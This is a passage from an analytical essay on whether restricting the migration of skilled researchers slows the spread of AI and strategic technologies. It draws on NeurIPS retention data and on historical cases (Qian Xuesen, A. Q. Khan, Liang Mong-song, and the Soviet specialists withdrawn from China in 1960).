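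Departures were already rising before 2018, the number of Chinese scientists in America was growing, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans. The study has no similar group unaffected by the China Initiative for comparison, so it can't show how much of the 75% the prosecutions caused. The survey makes it plausible that they caused some of it.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses CVs and publications to compare ethnically Chinese students with others before and after US-China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese students became 16% less likely to start an American doctorate, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, which is a loss to America without being an obvious gain for China.

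Visa limits can also lead companies to move jobs abroad. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, the economist Britta Glennon examined what American multinationals did after the annual H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. She compared companies that relied heavily on these visas with companies that didn't, and also studied later years in which a lottery decided who got one. Companies that couldn't get enough visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in China, India and Canada. On average, they added fewer than five foreign jobs for every ten visas they lost, but the most international firms added about nine.

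Few of these jobs were related to frontier AI. The mechanism still matters for the spread of AI capabilities, because an American company that expands its research office in Beijing trains people who can later join a Chinese competitor. Huang Wenhao followed roughly this path, from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory to 01.AI and ByteDance.

Suppose, in the waiting-time model, that a third of the 300 people who know a method come under suspicion because of their origins, and that their rate of carrying it to the rival rises by 75%. The expected wait then falls from 52 days to 43, a loss of nine days, whereas fully restricting a list of thirty people gained five. The 75% comes from Xie's count of departures across all fields and destinations, so the calculation only illustrates how little extra pressure it takes to cancel the benefit of a short list.

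### Counting who stays and who returns

Several recent figures on Chinese AI researchers seem to contradict each other. All are based on authors at the NeurIPS conference, but they cover different groups of people.

| Source | Whom it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-origin authors at American institutions in 2019 | 87 still at American institutions in 2025 |
| The Economist | Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree | 12% back in China in 2019, 28% in 2025 |
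| Carnegie Endowment | Authors by country of first degree and current workplace | 30 of Chinese origin in the US for each one of US origin in China |

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started with the 675 people who wrote 175 randomly chosen papers from the 2019 conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and worked or studied at an American institution. By 2025, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three to institutions in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed in the United States, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

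The sample is so small that the true stay rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The study also classed institutions by where they were headquartered, so someone who had moved to an American company's Beijing office could count as having stayed. Even so, the study is good evidence that established researchers did not leave in large numbers, despite the events of 2019 to 2025.

Ten departures in six years is about 1.7% of the group a year, close to the invented 2% in the waiting-time model. This rate probably overstates how often people carry a particular method to a particular rival, since half of the ten became university professors. NeurIPS had 25,677 authors in 2025. About 34% of them worked in America, and The Economist found that around 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. If these Chinese-educated researchers leave at the same rate, roughly 50 a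 year go to China. That would be few compared with the thousands of authors already there, though fifty well-chosen people could still matter.

The Economist found the rise in returnees from 12% to 28% by comparing its own sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors in 2025 with earlier data. The figures cover degrees from every foreign country and compare two different groups of people. The share may have risen because younger researchers are going home sooner after their doctorates, but a professor who returned to Beijing in 2012 and first published at NeurIPS in 2025 would also raise it. The Economist notes that Chinese academics have strong incentives to publish at the conference, while leading American researchers increasingly work for secretive companies.

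Reports of the 30-to-1 ratio have been misleading. The Straits Times described it as 30 Chinese researchers in America for each one in China who "made the opposite journey", and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* described it similarly, which could easily suggest that hardly any Chinese researchers go home. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* gives the equivalent figure for 2022 as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in America for every US-origin researcher in China, and defines Chinese origin by where people took their first degree. Under that definition, the ratio leaves out Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua University, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to found Moonshot AI.

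The same study reports that the United States "saw a net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025. That figure almost certainly compares where everyone in the sample took their first degree with where they work now, since about 34% worked in America and 13% took their first degree there, a difference of about 2,160 people. Some of those moves happened twenty years ago, so this doesn't seem to be a year's migration either.

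These numbers are consistent if most Chinese researchers already established in America stay, a growing share of younger ones go home, and more students never leave China. Other data fit this pattern. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that over nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in America five years later. For more recent graduates, the rate had fallen to roughly 83% by 2023. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers moving to America from all countries has dropped by 89% since 2017, although more still arrive than leave.

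A study of a Chinese company will naturally find people who went back to China, just as a study that starts in American laboratories will find many who stayed. This explains why DeepSeek, where most of the authors with American experience are now in China, looks like a case of mass return.

The largest effects of recent American policy may not be visible yet. IANS notes that many researchers in the 2025 sample chose where to study or work years earlier, before the latest visa limits and research cuts. McCarthy and colleagues counted at least 85 scientists in all fields who left American jobs for full-time posts at Chinese institutions between the start of 2024 and September 2025. More than half of them moved in 2025, and over half a dozen of the 85 were AI experts.

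### Ten who left and 87 who stayed

The security case for limits starts with how capable the returning researchers are. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the ten who went to China included two start-up founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the ten was Yang, whose company now makes some of the world's best open-weight models. Other researchers have taken their experience at leading American companies directly to Chinese competitors. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* names Wu Yonghui, who helped develop Google's Gemini models and now heads research at ByteDance's AI arm, and Yao Shunyu, who went from OpenAI to Tencent.

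Some evidence also suggests that cutting contact hurts Chinese science. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) found that after the China Initiative began, the average quality of papers fell for researchers in China who had previously worked with Americans, relative to other Chinese researchers. The fall was larger for the most productive researchers in this group and for those in fields that Americans dominated. This would be expected if working together had passed on know-how that the published papers did not.

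A ban aimed at people like Yang would have to exclude many others, though. If America had refused entry to all 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, it would have kept ten people from taking American experience to China, but it would also have lost the 87 who were still working for American institutions six years later. China would probably have gained many of those 87, who would have been less trained but just as talented. The ban would make sense only if ten American-trained researchers were worth more to China than the much larger number who might have stayed there under a ban, and America would have to manage without all 100.

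The main dispute is therefore over how much American training adds. It clearly helped some individuals, but Chinese researchers can now learn to build frontier models without it. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China. A strict American visa ban in 2005, when China had few places to learn advanced machine learning, might have slowed the spread of AI capabilities considerably. A ban today would mostly affect people who have good alternatives at home. If it applied only to new doctoral students, it would take about five years to reduce the number of American-trained graduates.

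American companies would feel the loss sooner. A leaked staff list cited by The Economist described about half the researchers in Meta's superintelligence laboratory as coming from China. The Economist also found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. Yu Xie, the Princeton sociologist who led the study of departures, told McCarthy and colleagues that Chinese universities regard recent American policy as "a gift from Trump". When Meta announced layoffs in April 2026, a Beijing recruiter interviewed by Mint booked a flight to California, with permission from some clients to match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries.

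China's travel approval requirements have also made it harder for researchers who return to China to leave again. If an American policy leads a researcher to try a job in Beijing for two years, the United States could lose that person for good.

Some people who worry about China's progress in AI still want the United States to admit more scientists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for tight controls on advanced chips and better protection of model weights, but also for easier immigration of AI scientists. This combination is reasonable because guards, access controls and prosecutions for theft can protect specific secrets from employees of any nationality, without turning away people who would probably have stayed. The United States made that mistake with the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, whom it deported to China in 1955.

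## Three engineers: Qian Xuesen, A. Q. Khan and Liang Mong-song

People who warn against driving experts away often cite Qian, and many of them credit him with giving China its missiles. People make similar claims about A. Q. Khan, who took European nuclear technology to Pakistan, and Liang Mong-song, a chip engineer who left Taiwan's TSMC for South Korea's Samsung and later joined SMIC in China. If one person can carry a strategic technology from one country to another, these three are among the most likely to have done so. Their cases also show how well the previous employer or government could judge what it stood to lose. American officials knew that Qian was exceptional, and TSMC had a contract meant to keep Liang from its rivals, but Khan's employer used him partly as a translator.

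### Waiting for knowledge to age

Qian, whom American records call Tsien Hsue-shen, came to the United States from China as a student in 1935. He became a protégé of the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán at the California Institute of Technology and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At the end of the war the army made him a temporary colonel and sent him to Germany, where he was one of the first to interview the captured rocket designer Wernher von Braun. Von Kármán wrote in a chapter of his memoirs, *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, that Qian was "an undisputed genius" at thirty-six.

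In 1950 Qian asked to visit his elderly parents in China. The request made an official uneasy, and the FBI then connected him with a 1930s social gathering that it suspected had been a Communist meeting. It revoked his security clearance, and two weeks later he announced that he was leaving for good. Day recounts in *A dragon in winter* that the US government held him without ever charging him, and that Qian's biographer Iris Chang found nothing in his immigration file showing that he was a spy or a Communist.

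The government could not decide whether to expel Qian. Defence officials thought his technical knowledge was too valuable to let China have, while immigration officials wanted him deported, according to an account from Seton Hall University. For five years he could not leave the Los Angeles area, and FBI agents read his mail and followed his family. Macmillan's *The American Promise*, a history textbook, adds that the government barred his research.

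Officials justified the long wait by claiming that after five years Qian would no longer know any valuable secrets. His secrets probably had lost their value, because rocket designs were changing quickly. *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*, a blog essay by danieltanfh95, quotes President Eisenhower as approving the release because Qian's classified information was "by now outdated by later research" and common knowledge in the Soviet bloc. The essay is polemical and dates the approval to 4 August 1955, a day after Qian's restraining order had ended, but the reasoning it attributes to Eisenhower matches the official defence of the delay.

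Qian's ability did not go out of date in the same way. He still knew how to choose a research problem, train students and judge whether a design was likely to work. He also kept learning, and in 1954 he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on the control of complex systems. Day thinks the government failed to see that Qian himself mattered far more than the information he had.

The United States kept others besides Qian from leaving. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy counted about 150 Chinese whom the government temporarily detained after 1951 because their technical skills might have helped the Communists. Officials decided case by case. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation* (1954) records that in June 1954 the attorney general agreed to start releasing students whose departure the Defense Department did not consider a threat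 to national security. Officials lifted the orders in 1955, but only 39 of the 150 left by the end of that year. Some of the others may have settled into American jobs while they waited, but many probably never meant to go.

Meanwhile, about 1,300 other Chinese students had left the United States, and the American government had paid all or part of the fare for about 930 of them. It was sorting these students by their likely value to China, as Chinese officials reportedly do with AI staff now. It did identify Qian as valuable. His restraining order ended on 3 August 1955, more than four months after all the others, according to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* (1955). He sailed for China on 17 September.

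Dan Kimball, a navy official who had tried for years to keep Qian in America, later called his departure "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Kimball was judging the loss by Qian's talent, not by how much China gained, which is harder to determine.

### What Qian added in China

In February 1956, soon after returning to China, Qian gave the government a plan for developing aviation and missile research. Later that year he became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the defence ministry's new missile organisation. Day notes that Qian first had to teach students the basics of aeronautical engineering. His lectures could raise the standard of the whole field in China, whereas at Caltech he had been one expert among many.

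Qian could tell Chinese leaders from experience that a missile programme was feasible, and he knew what kinds of laboratory and specialist it would need. This is the best evidence that he was decisive. A government with no experienced rocket engineers might have taken several more years to work that out, or wasted money on the wrong projects.

The Soviet Union supplied China with things no returning professor could bring, including complete missiles, drawings and, until 1960, specialists to explain them. China's first ballistic missile, which flew in November 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. Chinese engineers then developed a longer-range successor, the Dongfeng-2, mostly without Soviet help. It crashed on its first test in 1962, flew successfully in 1964 and carried a nuclear warhead in 1966.

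Nobody can say precisely how much of this Qian was responsible for. Chang, who wrote the standard biography, acknowledged that Qian's years in the missile programme remained murky. China's nuclear programme is a rough comparison, because it had the same government, similar Soviet help and other scientists in charge. It tested its first bomb in October 1964, less than four months after the Dongfeng-2 flew. China could evidently complete a very difficult weapons project without Qian leading it, so it would probably have built missiles without him too, though perhaps later.

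Some American accounts have exaggerated what Qian took with him. In 1999, a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox claimed that he had worked on the Titan, an American intercontinental missile, and "presumed" that the old spying allegations were true. But Qian left in September 1955, before the first Titan contract in October. Day suspected that the mistake came from the committee's staff, but Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*, found the same claim in a declassified Defense Intelligence Agency briefing. Even intelligence analysts may credit a rival's success to a famous emigrant without checking whether the dates fit.

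Holding Qian for five years probably delayed Chinese missiles by much less than five years. China was fighting in Korea until 1953 and had no missile programme until 1956. If he had gone home in 1950, he could have begun training students sooner, but he would have had no Soviet missiles to study and little money to spend. The United States also gave up his help with rockets when it revoked his clearance in 1950, but its missile work continued because it had many other rocket specialists.

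### How a translator saw the centrifuges

Khan moved from India to Pakistan in 1952 and left in 1961 to study in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium, according to the Transnational Institute's *Project Butter Factory*. In May 1972, with a new doctorate in metallurgy, he joined FDO, an engineering consultancy in Amsterdam. FDO belonged to a major contractor for the Dutch centrifuge programme, according to David Albright's *Peddling Peril*. That programme was part of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations, using technology that can also produce material for bombs.

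Khan was not supposed to see Urenco's most sensitive work. Under the treaty that set up the consortium, the three countries had to agree before a citizen of any other country could see it. But FDO needed someone to translate documents, and because of a misunderstanding it gave him secret Urenco papers. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, says he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translation. Staff also saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area.

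The Dutch security officer responsible never notified the joint commission that had to approve foreigners like Khan, and was later forced to retire for it. Officials had also assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see material relevant to nuclear proliferation. But vetting was meant to identify people likely to betray secrets to an enemy, and in the 1970s few people in Europe thought of Pakistan as an enemy or even as a country likely to build a bomb.

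Better vetting of Khan in 1972 might not have revealed a spy. The British file gives no reason to think he collected information for Pakistan before 1974, when India carried out its first nuclear test. His motives may have changed after that test, when he already had access. *Part 1* concludes that the Netherlands was largely to blame, but it relies on the British file, and Britain was a partner government with its own reasons to see the failure as Dutch.

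By 1975 there were several warnings. In August, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium began buying enrichment equipment from Urenco's suppliers. According to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Khan reportedly asked "suspicious questions" at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland, and FDO moved him off enrichment work in October. He returned to Pakistan in December. It later emerged that he had asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him.

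One colleague, Frits Veerman, told the Dutch secret service that Khan was spying. According to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the Dutch political party SP, the authorities arrested Veerman and questioned him for three days. They did not arrest Khan, who continued to visit the Netherlands.

In 2005, Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go and give it all their information so that it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. In Expatica's version of his account, the Americans also thought that cutting off Khan's access to Urenco would be enough. The Carnegie Endowment similarly reports that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

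Lubbers' story is hard to reconcile with the British file, in which the seriousness of Khan's actions became known only in 1979. Both could be true if the Dutch and Americans did not tell the British what they suspected. Lubbers was also recalling events thirty years later, and his version spares Dutch officials some of the blame. In either case, officials acted as if moving Khan to another position would stop him from leaking secrets, when he had already handled the documents that Pakistan needed.

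### Drawings, suppliers and skill

The most valuable thing Khan took was information. The Arms Control Association says he stole centrifuge designs and a list of about 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. The designs saved Pakistan years of development, and its buyers could use the list to find suppliers of equipment that Pakistan could not yet make. From Pakistan, Khan kept gathering information by writing to Urenco staff and contractors, sometimes through other people.

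A spy with a camera and no technical training could have stolen much of the same material, so this part of the case has little to do with tacit knowledge. Restricting Khan's movements would have worked only if officials had also kept him from the papers, because once he had copies he could have mailed them.

Khan's own skills helped too. He was a metallurgist who could read the documents in their original languages, had seen the machines and knew many of the people who made their parts. This let him judge what to buy and whether a supplier had sent the right thing. He also proved an effective manager and political operator. In July 1976 the Pakistani government gave him his own laboratory, with money and considerable freedom from other agencies.

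But Pakistan had begun its enrichment project before Khan came home. Its atomic energy commission had scientists working on it, including Ghulam Dastagir Alam, a theoretical physicist with a London doctorate. Khan's laboratory later produced the enriched uranium, and the commission did much of the work on the bomb itself. Pakistan tested its first weapons in May 1998, more than 22 years after Khan's return, though it could probably have built one by the late 1980s.

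The claim that Khan was decisive is therefore strongest for enrichment. Pakistan had capable physicists, but its industry was weak, and without the designs and suppliers it might have needed many more years to develop a working centrifuge. Pakistan was also trying to produce plutonium, the other main bomb material, so it might have built a weapon by that route. Khan probably brought the Pakistani bomb forward by years, but it is much less certain that Pakistan would never have built one without him.

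From the late 1980s Khan and a network of businessmen and engineers sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These sales better show how useful the designs were without him, because the buyers had different numbers of trained people. Iran received its first designs in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Libya bought designs, equipment and technical help, but lacked the engineers to make good use of them. When it gave up its programme in December 2003, it had never run a working enrichment plant, and much of the equipment was still in its packing cases.

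No list of Urenco's key personnel in 1972 would have included Khan. A ranking by output, like the one in the faulty-list calculation, would have put him near the bottom. He mattered because so few people in Pakistan had his experience, and his managers had no reason to compare him with specialists there.

### Liang's two years at a university

Liang earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, worked at the American chipmaker AMD and joined TSMC, now the world's largest contract chipmaker, in 1992. Business Next credits him with nearly 500 TSMC patents. He expected to become one of the two heads of research when his boss, Chiang Shang-yi, retired in 2006. TSMC chose others and assigned him to a programme for improving mature technologies, which he considered a demotion. He left in 2009.

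To deter Liang from joining a rival, TSMC held back half of the shares it awarded him as bonuses, and he would lose them if he worked for a competitor within two years of leaving (Chen 2015, *The Liang Mong-song Story*). Liang said he planned to spend time with his parents and teach at a Taiwanese university. Six months later he was a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which is part of the Samsung group.

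When TSMC's managers grew suspicious, Liang promised that he would not join Samsung "now or in the future". They believed him and paid for his 738,000 shares in three instalments. The shares were worth more than NT$100 million, or nearly three years of his average pay at TSMC. In July 2011, two months after collecting the last instalment, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's System LSI division, which made processors.

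He had probably begun helping Samsung much earlier. Lawyers hired by TSMC found that he had taught at Samsung's training institute, inside a factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. He taught one three-hour course a week but spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea. The contract delayed his official start at Samsung by about two years but may not have delayed the transfer of his knowledge.

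TSMC sued Liang in late 2011. The first court ruled partly in its favour but refused to bar him from Samsung, because TSMC had left him without work that suited his abilities. In May 2014 an appeal court barred him from working for Samsung in any capacity until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in August 2015. This was the first time a Taiwanese court had barred a former executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement had expired, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). The court also forbade him to reveal information about TSMC's research staff, so that Samsung could not use it to recruit more of them.

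The ruling came too late to have much effect. Samsung had begun mass production of its 14-nanometre chips in December 2014, and by August 2015 Liang had been its chief technology officer for four years. The ruling also left open how much he had disclosed. *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung* (Patterson, 2015) reports as fact that he leaked TSMC's 28-nanometre technology. Chen, who obtained the confidential appeal verdict, says the judges imposed the ban because they feared that Liang had infringed TSMC's secrets, which is a weaker finding.

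### Did Liang move two companies?

Samsung and SMIC both made unusually fast progress after hiring Liang.

| Company | When Liang joined | Most advanced process at the time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | July 2011, after teaching its staff from August 2009 | 32 nanometres | 14 nanometres in December 2014, at least six months ahead of TSMC's similar process |
| SMIC | October 2017 | 28 nanometres | 14 nanometres in late 2019, then a 7-nanometre-class chip by 2022 |

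At Samsung, Liang worked on the FinFET, a kind of transistor he had also worked on as an inventor at TSMC. TSMC also gave the court a report by outside experts who had compared four generations of chips under electron microscopes. Samsung's 65-nanometre chips resembled those of IBM, the original source of its technology. The next three generations looked more and more like TSMC's, and the experts called seven important features of the process nearly identical. They said it could be hard to tell the two companies' upcoming FinFET chips apart by structure.

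This is the most specific evidence that Liang transferred know-how, but TSMC, a party to the case, paid for it, and part of it fits badly with the dates. The resemblance began with the 45-nanometre process. Samsung was already making Apple's 45-nanometre processor for the first iPad in early 2010, so it must have settled much of that process before or soon after Liang arrived at the university. Samsung may have learned from other former TSMC staff or by taking TSMC's chips apart. The two companies also bought similar machines from the same suppliers, which may have led them to similar solutions.

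Samsung had other advantages, including enormous profits from memory chips and phones, thousands of engineers and Apple as a customer. Intel had been selling FinFET chips since 2012, so everyone in the industry knew the design worked. Five former TSMC colleagues had also gone to Samsung with Liang. If each of them knew a different part of the process, the group would have helped Samsung far more than Liang alone, as in the waiting-time model's example of a rival that needs people from several specialities.

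Samsung's lead did not last. In January 2015 the brokerage CLSA expected TSMC to lose 80% of Apple's new orders, but Apple split production of its next phone processor between the two companies. In 2016 it had TSMC make all of the following processor. Although TSMC had lost one of its best engineers, it was ahead again within two years because it still had most of its team, its machines and its money.

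The case for Liang is probably stronger at SMIC, because the company had fewer experienced engineers and was further behind. When he arrived, SMIC was struggling to get its best 28-nanometre process working well, and about two years later it was selling 14-nanometre chips. He submitted a resignation letter in December 2020, though he ended up staying. In it he claimed that he and more than 2,000 engineers had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in just over three years, work that would take other companies at least a decade. He had an obvious interest in making this claim, but real products followed. The US-person rule did not stop him or SMIC's other Taiwanese engineers.

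The 2,000 engineers are also evidence against Liang's individual importance. SMIC had started a 14-nanometre research project with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian institute Imec in 2015, two years before he arrived. The Taiwanese company UMC, a smaller rival of TSMC, reached 14 nanometres in 2017 without him. Chiang, his old boss, had joined SMIC's board in 2016, so Liang was not its only source of senior TSMC experience. The Dutch government would not let ASML deliver its most advanced lithography machine to SMIC, which therefore had to make smaller chips by slower and more expensive means. Liang may have been one of the few people able to lead that effort, but he could not make up for the lack of the machine.

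Liang probably saved SMIC several years, because he knew which problems to expect and which solutions TSMC and Samsung had already tried. He may also have moved Samsung from slightly behind TSMC to slightly ahead. That was enough to alarm TSMC's investors, but Samsung would almost certainly have made FinFET chips without him.

### A place ready to receive them

All three men joined organisations that could use what they knew. Qian had classes of students, Soviet designs to study and a government willing to fund missiles. Khan had a laboratory, a purchasing network and physicists who already understood the theory. Liang had factories worth billions of dollars and large teams of working engineers. Others supplied nearly everything each man lacked, so he could concentrate on the problems he understood best.

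Studying only famous cases like Qian, Khan and Liang overstates the influence of an average specialist, because it leaves out the people whose knowledge went unused. A thousand or more Chinese scientists and students left America in the same period as Qian, and most of them are now forgotten, including some who knew a great deal but joined universities without equipment or had to give up research for political reasons. The famous cases can show what the departures that mattered had in common, but not how likely any particular departure is to matter.

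An employer or government losing an engineer usually finds it hard to judge how useful that person could be elsewhere. It knows how well its own team would manage without them, but to estimate the danger it also needs to know which skills the rival is short of and whether the rival has the money and staff to use them. Qian was replaceable in California but extremely useful in Beijing. Khan had been a minor employee in Amsterdam before he became the head of a national laboratory in Pakistan.

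The recipients revealed some of this in advance. Pakistan was already buying from Urenco's suppliers while Khan was still at FDO. Samsung's group had given Liang a university post and a class of its own engineers. According to the State Department, Qian's was the only individual case that the Chinese negotiator raised at the Geneva talks in 1955. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) told its delegation on 7 August that it had cited a letter from Qian as evidence that the United States was still making it hard for students to return. American officials could have learned from this that Qian was the person China wanted most.

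An AI company's hiring may be harder to interpret. A rival that makes large offers to dozens of researchers at once does not reveal which of them has the knowledge it lacks.

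## Soviet specialists: recalled from China in 1960, paid to stay home after 1991

When Qian Xuesen became head of China's missile academy in 1956, Soviet specialists were already working across Chinese industry. Moscow called them home in the summer of 1960. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments paid Russian weapons scientists to go on working in Russia. Both policies covered large groups rather than a short list of essential people, since the recall applied to every Soviet specialist in China and the payments went to a large part of the weapons workforce.

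### What the experts taught

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build the "156 Projects", heavy-industry complexes modelled on Soviet ones. The final number was 139, at a planned cost of about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) cite a Soviet count of 5,092 technical staff who worked in China between 1952 and 1959, but warn that no total is reliable.

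Each expert was supposed to stay about three years. Experts helped choose sites, directed construction, taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and trained supervisors in planning and quality control. In the steelworks they introduced a sampling method that cut the time needed to find the chemical composition of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a bad batch while making it instead of scrapping it afterwards. They also had each shift inspect its machines before handing them over. A factory could have the right equipment and drawings and still lack these practices.

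The nuclear programme received similar help. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) describes six agreements, signed between 1954 and 1958, that covered everything from uranium mining to building and testing a bomb. Soviet specialists did the key design work, installed and adjusted equipment, and trained the operators. A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 of them in his ministry, while Russian sources put the total for the whole programme at 640.

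Moscow limited what the specialists could say. Each bomb expert could lecture only on the part of a 1951 design he had been responsible for, and a missile general had orders to discuss only equipment that China had already received. These limits, which resembled the American deemed export rule, made some advisers almost useless. A 1957 report to the Soviet leadership described several who had not been told what was secret. They feared punishment, so they said little or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers.

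Where Moscow did allow teaching, a small group could train a much larger one. In January 1958, 103 Soviet specialists began teaching a Chinese artillery unit to operate the R-2, an ageing Soviet missile. They taught one to one for three months, and then the Chinese ran the training themselves. By late July, according to Shen and Xia, 1,357 Chinese soldiers were proficient. If Moscow had recalled all 103 specialists that August, it would have removed only about 7% of the people in China known to have the skill.

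### Six weeks in the summer of 1960

In June 1959, the year before he recalled the specialists, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suspended delivery of a teaching model of an atomic bomb and technical documents that he had promised China. He had come to fear that Mao Zedong would drag the Soviet Union into a war. By one Russian account, the model had already been in guarded railway cars for about half a year.

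The nuclear specialists began leaving in June 1960, before Moscow had announced any general recall. According to a Chinese statement quoted by Taiwan Today, Moscow gave notice on 16 July that all the specialists would leave within a month. On 18 July, Khrushchev told East Germany's leaders that he was withdrawing the about 1,500 Soviet specialists in China (*Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, 1960). China later put the number at 1,390. The last of the nuclear specialists had left by 23 August. They took important blueprints, although some left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues.

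Khrushchev said he recalled the experts because China had made their work impossible. The Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) complained that Chinese officials were pressing political pamphlets on the experts, ignoring their advice and sometimes burning their written recommendations. But the Soviet government had offered to bring the experts home in 1956 and 1958, and each time China asked to keep them. China's leaders evidently believed that their own engineers still had a lot to learn.

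By China's count, the Soviet Union also cancelled 343 contracts and dropped 257 scientific and technical projects. The Soviets had promised to help build 30 nuclear facilities. In September 1960 only nine were complete, and nine others had to shut down because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials. The designs for 14 were unfinished. Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not mastered the key technology.

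### How long did the recall delay the bomb?

China tested a nuclear device on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the last Soviet nuclear specialist left. In July 1959, just after losing the teaching model, China's leaders had planned to spend eight years developing the bomb, but it took just over five.

Historians disagree more about the value of Soviet help than about whether its withdrawal hurt China. The official Chinese history says that Soviet support was so incomplete that China had to develop the bomb by its own "single-handed efforts". *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019) disputes this. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* cites a Soviet claim that the aid saved China at least 15 years, and contrasts it with research by two Chinese defence scholars, Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, on technology that the Soviets described vaguely or never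 delivered. Liu and Liu found, for example, that China had to solve the problems of its nuclear fuel plant alone.

Shen and Xia take a middle position. They conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements, and that the recall slowed the work, perhaps considerably, but did not stop it. They don't estimate the length of the delay.

We can still set a rough upper limit on the delay. When the Soviet leaders suspended delivery of the teaching model in June 1959, they told China that it would need at least two more years to produce material for a bomb. If they were right, China could not have tested one before mid-1961 even with full Soviet help, so losing that help delayed the test by at most about three years and four months. The Soviets may have exaggerated the two years, since they were arguing that China did not need the model yet. But Soviet deliveries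 to Chinese industry were nearly always late, and China would still have had to build the device once it had the material. I would guess the delay was one to three years.

The aid may still have saved China much more time than the recall took away. By 1960 the Soviets had already given some 260 Chinese training and experience in nuclear engineering and design, helped China find uranium, and built it a research reactor. Chinese scientists also had other sources of training. The Nuclear Museum notes that Qian Sanqiang, sometimes called the father of the Chinese bomb, spent over a decade studying in Paris before he returned in 1948. He did not need a Soviet expert to teach him nuclear physics, though he could not have supplied a uranium enrichment plant.

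The withdrawal may also have made China more determined. Its leaders named the bomb project "596" after the year and month in which Khrushchev reneged. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called that decision a blunder because it came too late to stop the project and left Moscow with no leverage over it.

### Plants with machines but no teachers

The recall interrupted the 156 Projects at different stages, which let Giorcelli and Li separate the value of Soviet training from that of Soviet machinery. They followed 304 steel plants that had all started up with old Chinese equipment while waiting for Soviet deliveries. By the time the Soviets left, 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 only machinery, and 115 neither.

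Luck seems to have largely determined which plants got Soviet equipment and training. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to get a copy of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed Taiyuan's furnace before the Soviets could ship it. The training team reached China late because its translators were slow to learn Chinese, and it had time to teach only at Baotou before the recall. An American steel expert who visited in the early 1960s found careful quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers with equally modern equipment were copying Soviet products without understanding them and producing an enormous amount of scrap.

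Baotou and Tangshan were typical. Plants that got only machinery took about two years to produce noticeably more than plants that got nothing. Their lead peaked at 12.0% in the seventh year, then shrank, and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years.

Two years after the transfer, plants that received training as well as machinery were making 7.9% more steel than plants that received only machinery. The gap grew to 19.1% after 20 years and 48.7% after 40. Both groups used similar amounts of coke and iron and similar numbers of workers, so extra inputs do not explain the difference.

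The trained plants did better partly because they could replace their Soviet equipment, which was out of date by the late 1960s. They were much more likely to adopt continuous casting, a newer way of turning molten steel into slabs, and to develop a faster steelmaking process that used oxygen. Plants that had received only machinery were no more likely to adopt either technique than plants that had received nothing. Soviet teachers had encouraged the trained plants to set up research laboratories, and many of these plants later ran their own schools for technicians.

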